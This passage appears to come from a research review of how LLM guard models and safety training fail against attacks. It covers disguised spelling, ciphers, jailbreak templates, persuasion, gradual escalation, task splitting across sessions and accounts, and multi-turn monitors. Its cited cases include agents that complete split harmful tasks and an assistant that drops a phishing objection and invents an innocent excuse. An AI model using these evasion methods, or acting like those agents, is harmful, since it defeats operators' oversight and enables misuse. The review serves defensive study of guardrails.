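| Ciphers | 100% | 43–100% | 0–100% |
| Veiled expressions | 32% | 3–9% | Not measured |

Granite Guardian missed few attacks that used typos or disguised keywords, but the Granite models also flagged many harmless prompts with the same changes. With one type of disguise, each model flagged at least 92% of the harmless prompts. The models had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. This might suit a service whose users have no reason to disguise words, but it would also flag harmless prompts from people who type badly.

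Typos and disguised keywords can get past a guard because of how it splits text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token that appeared many times in the guard's training data, while an altered spelling may break into several tokens that rarely or never appeared together there. The guard then misses the request, although the main model can often still work out the word from its context.

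Enciphering a request is a more extreme form of rephrasing. When the attacker could choose the cipher, 12 of the 15 guard configurations missed every harmful prompt. Guards that did flag enciphered harmful prompts usually flagged enciphered harmless ones too, so they were reacting to the cipher rather than the content.

The main remedy for character-level disguise is normalization, in which ordinary code converts text to a standard form before the guard scores it. The code can replace look-alike characters with the usual letters, remove invisible characters and repair spacing, so the guard receives familiar tokens. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning the input could reduce the problem with typos, but they did not test this.

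Normalization can corrupt program code, product numbers, names and text in other scripts, and it reverses only the disguises its programmers anticipated. An operator can reduce these problems by scoring both the original and the cleaned text and blocking the request if either score reaches the threshold. This doubles the guard's computation and may add false alarms.

Veiled expressions use ordinary, correctly spelled words, so normalization leaves them unchanged and a guard can catch them only by inferring their implied meaning. Bassani and Sanchez wrote theirs by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Every configuration except the Granite models missed between 21% and 51% of these expressions.

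The second half of their study covers adversarial attacks, which wrap a request in extra material or append material to it. One group of attacks used 84 jailbreak templates from online forums. On average, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of harmful prompts placed in these templates. But each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one template, and the same was true for eight other configurations.

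Bassani and Sanchez also reworded one published role-play template while keeping its logic. The Granite models, which had missed at most 2% of harmful prompts in the original versions, missed between 29% and 98% in the reworded ones, again counting the best variant for each prompt. They concluded that these models may have been trained on the original or something similar. Rephrasing can therefore stop a guard model from recognising a known attack, as well as from classifying a request correctly.

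### Public prompts and new ones

Memorization could also explain why Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy in Young's test fell from 91.0% on prompts from published collections to 33.8% on new ones. The test used 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones, across 21 categories. Accuracy on the new prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the 57-point drop.

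However, the two sets differ in the share of prompts a guard should block. Young expected a guard to block 135 of the 145 new prompts, or 93%. By the study's totals, the published set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, so a guard should have blocked only 62%. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore be much less accurate on the new set, even if it recognizes harm equally well in both.

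The published totals are enough to work out recall, the share of harmful prompts a model catches, within a narrow range. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy, from 51.1% to 24.8%, came from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, which the change in mix doesn't explain.

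Karne's test gives some evidence that Qwen3Guard had not simply memorized public prompts, because it also caught most new wordings that were blunt or plain. Each request appeared once in its original wording and twice in new wordings, so at least half of the blunt and plain versions were new. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 89% of the plain ones. Even if all of its misses here were new wordings, it caught nearly nine in ten of the new blunt and plain versions. It failed mainly when the wording was indirect. The requests came from public collections, however, so familiarity with their subjects may have helped.

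Young's new prompts are not paraphrases of the public ones either. Some present harmful aims as research or company business, which fits Karne's finding about indirect wording. Others are customers' pleas for refunds outside the return period. Whether to refuse these depends on the shop's policy, and a guard that checks for violence, crime and hate isn't designed to block them. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show that the guards' policies cover the same prompts.

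Indirect wording and mismatched policies most plausibly caused much of Qwen3Guard's fall, and leaked prompts may have added to it. Separating these causes would require testing the guards on the same harmful requests in both public and new wordings, under a policy they had been given.

Some guards answered prompts instead of giving a verdict on them, a failure that accuracy alone doesn't capture. Young found that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. In some cases the guard itself produced the harmful text it was supposed to flag. Some prompts evidently brought back the behaviour these models had before they were trained as guards.

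The operator's wording matters too. Young gave five of the guards the same prompts under seven sets of instructions, most borrowed from other guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a larger difference than many changes by an attacker would produce.

### When rewording changes little

In most of these studies, the guard judged the reworded text itself. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) instead tested 19 guards on whether an agent's next action was safe. The researchers took 1,220 recorded steps and reworded only the user's instruction, leaving the action, the earlier steps and the correct label unchanged.

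When only the spacing changed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used here as a judge, changed 12.7% of its verdicts. Without such a control, changes that are only noise can look like effects of rewording.

With this noise subtracted, English rewording changed at most 1.4% of verdicts for any general-purpose model and at most 3.5% for any guard built specifically for agents. These rates count individual verdicts, while Pinneri and Louizos count a text as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label. If each rewording had a 1.4% chance of changing the verdict, ten independent rewordings would flip about 13% of texts by their measure, so part of the gap between the two studies' headline numbers comes from how they count.

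Most of the evidence in these agent tests was outside the reworded text. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdict with and without the user's instruction in all 3,660 comparisons, so it could decide from the action and the steps before it. Rewording an instruction that the guard doesn't need can't change much, but an attacker who can influence the action or the earlier steps has more control than this test accounts for.

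Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% in the spacing test. With Amharic instructions, the share of unsafe steps that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 percentage points. Some mid-sized models made the opposite error, and the share of safe steps they blocked rose by up to 5 points. The changes clustered in a few instructions. Translating one harmless request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish raised another guard's block rate from 12% to 92% of the steps.

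### Training on reworded examples

One remedy is augmentation, which adds reworded copies of requests to the training data, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To find out which reworded copies help, Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again blocked 1% of ordinary messages. The second column below covers only the indirect test requests that Gemma answered, and the last covers harmless requests with an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

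| Added training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with an alarming word flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of bluntness | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
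| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Rewording only the harmful training examples raised recall the most, but it taught the guard a new shortcut, which was to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Every indirectly worded example was now labeled "unsafe", so the guard flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of these false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall.

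Harmless examples can create the opposite shortcut. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the originals-only training, and the guard's recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many of those prompts were indirectly worded, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording is safe. Augmentation works only if each style of writing appears under both labels, and a developer can't do this for styles nobody has thought of. Even the last version in the table flags far more harmless requests with alarming words than the untrained guard did.

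### Training for consistent scores

Consistency training doesn't need a human label for each example. In the method of Pinneri and Louizos, the guard scores every paraphrase of an answer, software picks one target score for the set, and training moves each score towards it. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the safety scores and *t* is the target, training reduces

loss = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

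The choice of target determines whether a consistent guard is also accurate, since a guard can reach a flip rate of zero by rating everything safe. Using an average as the target tended to push safety scores up, and accuracy fell.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore convert the scores to the same kind of scale as the raw-score gap, then choose a target based on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th. For example, invented safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 have an average of 0.47, but two of the wordings score much safer than the others, so the target is 0.25 and training pulls those two down. The loss for this set is 0.24.

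The average flip rate across the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups fell for all six guards. It dropped from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels, rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth. The training adjusts only a small set of added parameters and runs on one graphics processor, so it needs little computing power.

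The gains carried over only partly to styles outside the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Unsafe answers flipped less often for all six guards, but safe answers flipped more often for three of them. For the larger Granite Guardian, that rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. An operator would see these added flips as false alarms on unusual but harmless writing.

Dividing the scores by a temperature takes less computation, but it can't solve the problem. It moves every probability towards 0.5 without moving any across it, so every verdict at that threshold stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%, but no label changed, so the rate must have fallen because answers from other groups moved into the ambiguous one.

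### Judging the answer as well

An operator can have the guard check what the main model writes, instead of making it better at recognizing reworded requests. A harmful answer has to contain the harmful information to be useful, however gently the person asked. Rewording may also weaken an attack before there is an answer to check. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), automatic paraphrasing got 16.1% of 1,440 jailbreaks past a filter for known attacks, but only 1.4% succeeded against the whole system.

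But answers also have surface cues, such as refusal language. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "harmless". Each label is reasonable, but a guard trained on them can learn that refusal language makes an answer safe.

The team tested this by adding a stock refusal to harmful answers and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful answers, at least one of three refusals changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Unrelated control sentences did so for 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts on about 5%, close to their control rates. The team cut the average rate in seven other guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a few internal components, without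 retraining.

The wording of a request can also affect a guard's verdict on the answer, even though that verdict should depend only on the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the wording changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, compared with 6% for the guard that the paper introduces. Guards with separate instructions for judging requests and answers largely avoided the problem.

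Scoring the answer entirely without the request would give up the context that Anthropic's exchange classifier relies on. An operator who wants protection against both kinds of error could score the answer once alone and once with the request, and block it if either score reaches the threshold. This would require a second guard run on every answer and would block any harmless answer that either check flagged.

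## Escalation over many messages

Escalation spreads a harmful aim over several messages instead of hiding it in one through rewording. In **gradual escalation**, the attacker moves a single conversation step by step towards the harmful request. In **task splitting**, the attacker divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, sends them separately and combines the answers.

### Two ways to spread a request

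The standard example of gradual escalation is Crescendo, an attack that opens with a general question and then builds on the main model's own replies. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reports high success rates on every system tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 3.

Defences that stop single-message attacks may not stop Crescendo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a main model with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. In earlier tests, single-message attacks on such models succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten messages succeeded 54.2% of the time, although the model that scored them did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

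*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared Crescendo with task splitting. The attacker had a weak model that never refused but could not answer 50 difficult biosecurity questions, and wanted help from a stronger model that often refused. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. For task splitting, it uses the better of the paper's two methods. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

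| Main model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Task splitting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly all of the direct questions but answered about half of the parts. It did not help against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

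Agents are vulnerable in the same way. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents 253 harmful office and software tasks, first whole and then split into about six parts each, clearing the conversation between parts. Six of the agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. They refused one or more parts in only 6% to 17% of the split tasks. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks, but 43% to 68% of the split ones. Most of the other split tasks failed because the agents made mistakes, not because they refused.

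The team also ran Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 4.1 on the separate parts, and each guard labelled about 97% of them harmless. Human checkers agreed with the guards' labels on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150. The guards were therefore mostly right about the text they received, so a more accurate guard that still checked one part at a time would let the same tasks through.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how separating the parts of a harmful task affects the success rate. They gave nine main models the same parts of two harmful tasks in three ways, and counted a success when the results met at least half of a list of criteria. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were successive messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Separation made no meaningful difference for two of the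 models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a guard misses when it reads too little

A guard that checks only the latest message lacks the context to interpret a request like "write an article about that", so it may catch the attack only when the user states the aim openly. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small text classifiers on 500 five-message escalations, each ending in an openly harmful request. One flagged 96% of the conversations, but it would have missed 71% if they had stopped after the fourth message. The other flagged every conversation, usually by the second message. However, all 500 followed one template, and this second classifier had partly learned to recognize its wording.

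A guardrail that reads only the current request can also miss what that request refers to. Suppose the online shop has already refunded a customer $450, and the customer writes, "Please do the same for my other order." The assistant replies, "Done, it should arrive by Friday." Neither message mentions a refund or an amount, but together with the earlier messages, they record a second $450 payment.

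Scoring the request and answer together helps because each can supply meaning that the other lacks. For Anthropic's exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues counted two serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. Two failures are too few for a precise comparison, but the exchange classifier also took longer to break. The one universal jailbreak against it took a reported 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the older pair. The hired attackers mostly disguised content within a single exchange, so these results are only indirect evidence about slow escalation.

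Long conversations also force guards to leave text out. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) calculate that 24 messages of 256 tokens each need about 38 million comparisons per layer. Their own detector summarizes each message separately and then compares the summaries, which requires less computation. It still processes only the first 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages, including the assistant's, so an attacker's early messages are left out once the conversation passes 12 exchanges.

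Giving a guard more of the conversation does not always make it more accurate. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested guards on attacks written by people and by a language model. The main models were told to comply, so nearly all the protection came from the guards. The researchers set each threshold so that the guard stopped 5% of harmless conversations, and counted an attack as successful if at least one harmful answer reached the user.

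| Guard model | What it read | Human-written attacks that succeeded | Generated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Latest exchange | 68.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Whole conversation | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Whole conversation | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Latest exchange | 56.2% | 21.2% |
| WildGuard | Latest exchange | 62.9% | 13.0% |

Llama Guard did much worse on the generated attacks when it also read the earlier messages. Reading them made almost no difference on the human-written attacks, where the percentages imply a gap of one conversation out of 89. The human-written attacks were harder for every guard in the table except Llama Guard when it read the whole conversation. The harmless chats used alongside them were real, and real chats may also be harder to tell apart from attacks than generated ones.

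Some guard models may use conversation history better than others. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 1B and the smallest Qwen3Guard on whole transcripts, comparing human-written escalations with harmless chats of the same length. A randomly chosen attack received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless chat 69.5% of the time with Llama Guard and 99.7% of the time with Qwen3Guard. Each conversation had only three user messages, so the result is weak evidence about long conversations.

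### Scoring a whole conversation

A simple way to judge a conversation is to combine the scores of its messages. If each score is the probability that a message is harmful, the chance that at least one of *n* messages is harmful is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose the shop's guard blocks at 0.5, and a customer works up to a forbidden refund over four messages that all score lower than that:

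| Message | Its own score | Combined score so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The last figure is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.55). No single message's score reaches the threshold, but the combined score passes it at the third message.

The same formula penalizes long conversations. A customer who sends twenty harmless messages that score 0.05 each ends with a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. The shop would have cut this customer off at the fourteenth message.

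The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that the messages are independent, so that one message being harmful doesn't change the chance that the next one is. Messages in a real conversation are not independent, because the same person is usually writing about the same subject. If all twenty messages score 0.05 because they mention a product name that raises the guard's score, the scores repeat a single piece of weak evidence, and the true chance of harm may still be about 0.05.

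Dependence between messages can also hide an attack. If a task is split into four messages that each score 0.05, their combined score is only 0.19, even if together they complete something dangerous. The score is low because the formula estimates the chance that at least one message is harmful on its own, while the harm in a split task comes from combining the messages.

Averaging the scores avoids penalizing long conversations but can miss attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) considers an average in which later messages count up to twice as much as the first. For the four refund messages, this average is 0.36. No weighted average can exceed the highest score in the conversation, so an attacker who keeps every message below the threshold is never blocked, however long the attack lasts.

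Mishra and colleagues tested a more elaborate formula on 1,200 synthetic conversations with eight user messages each. Half were attacks and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The formula combined how far the conversation had drifted from its opening, how much sensitive detail had built up, and whether the assistant was refusing less often. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. This was partly because it treated people's names as sensitive details, and harmless conversations about figures such as Marie Curie contained more names than some of the attacks.

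When a small neural network learned how to combine the signals, it flagged only 0.8% of the harmless conversations. But its training conversations came from the same generator as the test conversations, and GPT-4o-mini separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly just by reading the transcripts, which suggests that the test was easy. A version of the network trained on reworded synthetic conversations ranked human-written attacks above harmless chats about 92% of the time, which was better than Llama Guard but worse than Qwen3Guard on the same chats.

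### Monitors that follow a conversation

A sequential monitor updates its judgement as each message arrives. In Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *DeepContext*, a team at the company Highflame describes one that carries forward a list of numbers summarizing the conversation so far. At message *t* it computes

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the new message, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, and *f* is learned in training. The monitor doesn't reprocess old messages, so each new message takes roughly the same time, under 20 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor. The final classifier also receives *e*ₜ directly, so that a long harmless history doesn't hide one blatant request.

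DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for both Granite Guardian and Llama Prompt Guard 2. The attacks in this test had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so a monitor could improve its score just by flagging longer conversations. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in CoSafe, a public test set where every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so a program that only counted messages would separate the two perfectly.

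A detector from Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler caught 92.1% of attacks in a test of 14,038 conversations, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. Its false positive rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the alternatives they tried. The 95.9% figure would be lower on a service where attacks are much rarer than in the test set, because there would be more harmless conversations to flag by mistake for each real attack.

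Other monitors try to find the moment when a conversation becomes dangerous. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a system called TurnGate reads the conversation history and the main model's next answer before it is sent, and blocks the first answer that would enable harm. *SpecGuard* (2026) instead defines the forbidden pattern as an explicit property of the whole dialogue, which software can check.

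*Conf-Guard* gives a method for setting the threshold. The operator collects a sample of attack conversations, marks where each becomes harmful, and picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. If the operator asks for 90% protection, a new attack is mathematically guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of being stopped before a harmful answer appears. This guarantee holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the sample. When the researchers calibrated the system on some attack strategies and tested it on others, it reached the requested level of protection in most cases but not all.

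The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms, since a system that blocks everybody meets it. With false refusals held at 5%, the best version of *Conf-Guard* that Zhang and colleagues selected let 47.2% of the human-written attacks succeed. It did better than any guard in the table above, but an operator who wanted to stop 90% of these attacks would have to accept more than 5% false refusals.

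Harmless conversations in a test need to resemble real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, 2026) tested a detector based on gradients, the directions in which a text would push the main model's parameters during training. The detector ranked human-written attacks above synthetic harmless conversations 98% of the time. With realistic harmless conversations, it worked best when it read a single message without the earlier ones. Sheta recommends short windows and thresholds that depend on length.

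### Finding the parts of a split task

Detecting a harmful task that has been split into parts usually requires following a user across conversations. Brown and colleagues first measured how well Llama Guard 3 8B recognized the individual parts. It ranked a part of a harmful task as more harmful than a part of a harmless one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 71% for ordinary jailbreaks. Training the guard on examples of both attacks raised the figures to 76% for split tasks and 89% for jailbreaks.

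The team then tried judging each user by up to about a hundred of their latest requests. This worked when half of a user's requests were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of that set. The team instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. For Llama 3 70B, this raised the ranking figure from 71% to 86%, and it required storing a few requests and running one extra check. Adding harmless requests still caused many more false alarms, because a mostly harmless history looks more like an ordinary user's.

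Giving a judge model complete logs is not a safe substitute for selecting what it reads. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared a judge that read complete logs with one that read each session separately, on 26 attacks. The judge with complete logs caught five of the 12 attacks that were invisible in any single session, but it missed six that the session-by-session judge had caught, apparently because the surrounding material diluted the evidence.

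*Magnet*, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps an inventory of the attack components each user has received instead of a selection of messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components the assistant supplied. Software adds these to the user's inventory and flags the user once the inventory contains a set fraction of any attack's list. Repeated components and harmless sessions leave the inventory unchanged.

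On 336 test histories, a monitor that read each session separately caught 44.6% of attackers, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and *Magnet* caught 75.0%, with about 95% of flags correct for both. *Magnet*'s main advantage appeared when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message monitor and from 73% to 66% for *Magnet*.

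The inventory works only for attacks whose components somebody has listed, and Isak and Dressman tried just two attacks. Because the inventory never shrinks, a person who teaches computer security could gradually fill one through legitimate work, much as twenty harmless messages add up to 0.64.

### Separate accounts and long gaps

All of these monitors depend on correctly grouping related messages. A conversation-level guard checks each conversation separately, so an attacker's earlier messages don't count against them when they return a week later. A per-user monitor can connect the two conversations if the operator has kept the history, but not if the attacker opens another account. When two accounts each ask the shop for a $450 refund, the messages can be identical whether the accounts belong to two customers or one. Linking accounts through payment details or devices may help, but it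 requires information from outside the conversation.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried grouping requests by apparent purpose instead of by account. One small network learned to place parts of the same harmful task close together, and a second helped avoid grouping people who merely shared a topic. The system caught more than 76% of harmful aims it had not seen in training and flagged under 0.2% of harmless requests.

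Four months later, a harder test from the same first author gave a very different result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 91 programming tasks that main models refuse when asked directly. For each part of a task, the researchers collected harmless requests for exactly the same piece of code, 11,393 in all. A monitor could block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. *TwinGate* stopped no attacks within those limits, and settings that met only the first limit blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The most effective practical monitor within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

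The monitors could often identify what a request would provide, but they failed because they couldn't identify who would combine the answers. Blocking every request for a useful piece of code would also block people who wanted it for ordinary work. Some monitors did reduce first-attempt success when there were fewer matching harmless requests or when groups of users were easier to recognize. Sun and colleagues found that retries removed much of this protection. Against one monitor, attackers succeeded 8.75% of the time on the first attempt and 98.75% of the time when they could try a second time.

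## Persuasion and claims of permission

Persuasion states the harmful request openly and adds a reason to grant it. It can lead the main model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, or the guard model to pass a request or answer it would otherwise have blocked. Success against one model doesn't imply success against the other. For example, a customer's story about overdue rent could get the shop's assistant to comply while the guard still flags the message.

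Most published results are about the main model. Some titles suggest otherwise because many researchers use "guardrail" to mean the refusals a developer trains into that model.

### Arguing with the main model

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues catalogued forty persuasion techniques in thirteen groups and used persuasive language to jailbreak language models. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues condensed the groups most relevant to jailbreaks into six, including appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency. The original techniques may now be much less effective against well-defended systems. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five of them on commercial models, and all performed poorly where safeguards were strong.

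The largest experiments come from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. They based their prompts on psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, and paired each persuasive prompt with a similar one that left the principle out. The model complied with 33.3% of requests without persuasion and 72.0% with it.

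GPT-4o mini was a small model that didn't reason before answering. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested the reasoning models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The 2025 column below covers only the insult requests.

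| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Insults, 2025 | Drugs, 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Authority | A famous expert's name | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request, granted first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
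| Social proof | Word that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie or shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

In the 2026 study, all seven persuasion principles raised compliance in all three reasoning models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But the commitment principle is closer to a short escalation than to an argument, since the model first answers a milder version of the request. Excluding commitment lowers the average increase from 16 percentage points to about 12. The researchers warn against ranking the principles because the effects depended heavily on the wording of each prompt.

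Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This makes an effect easier to detect, but a rise of 16 points on these borderline requests is weak evidence of how persuasion affects requests that a model refuses every time.

Claiming a legitimate purpose can raise a model's compliance more than commanding it to answer. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested a small medical model that complied with 29.0% of unmodified requests. Compliance rose to 53.1% when the request was presented as help with a medical exam and to 43.7% when it was presented as a doctor's consultation. Commands to answer or to ignore the rules added only 3 to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Some of the answers given after a claimed purpose might be appropriate if the claim were true, but the model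 could not verify it.

The language of a request can matter as much as its persuasive framing. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), persuasive framing raised jailbreak success for two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, in most of the Indian languages and risk categories tested. Against a Llama model in the same study, harmful requests without persuasive framing succeeded over 60% of the time in Marathi and Punjabi, compared with 27% in English.

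These studies used prepared prompts, whereas a real persuader can respond to a refusal. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues had one language model press another to write an essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the safety of vaccines. The persuading model received the essay's position and a rough plan for five turns, but made up its own arguments. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.20 played both roles, against each other and against copies of themselves. The target wrote the essay in 155 of 540 conversations (29%).

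Most of these essays came within the first three turns. The target had written one by the first turn in 6% of conversations, by the second in 22% and by the third in 26%. In about a fifth of the successful conversations, the target wrote the essay on the first turn and so never refused. Opus wrote the essay in 51% of its conversations, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. The Holocaust denial topic produced one essay in 90 conversations, but the arguing model sometimes declined to ask for it, so the target's refusals explain only part of that low count.

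Argument alone doesn't explain the 29%, because the arguing model was instructed to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character if the target kept refusing, and the judging model counted essays that carried a disclaimer. How recently the target was trained mattered more than its size. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, gave in at least 78% of the time on average, whichever model was arguing, while replacing the large Qwen3.5 with a much smaller model from the same family changed the rate by at most 9 percentage points.

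### What attackers claimed in practice

Real attackers often make much less effort. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. The logs came from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated disguises.

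One of the most common claims was that the attacker owned the equipment under attack. Other attackers called the work a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. One attacker stored a claim of permission in the assistant's persistent memory, so every later session started with it.

A single claim could reverse a correct judgement. An assistant helping with a bulk-mail operation had described the plan as close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages. The operator replied that they were former users of that service. The assistant then dropped its objection, although the emails had not changed, and made up an innocent explanation for why the data files carried the names of other companies.

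Other claims failed or worked only for a time. Some assistants asked for a link to the bounty programme or a written agreement before testing a company's systems. Another built the basic version of an attack tool before it began to object. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

Talos gives no success rate, and its sample includes only people who carelessly exposed their logs, so its analysis shows that plain claims can work but not how often. It also doesn't separate trained refusals from guard models, so it can't show whether these claims got past a guard model.

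### Arguing with a judge

The closest substitute for tests of guard models is research on language models that grade other work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to score incorrect solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive sentences, such as flattery or a claim that an expert had checked the work, but left the maths unchanged, so any increase in the score was an error.

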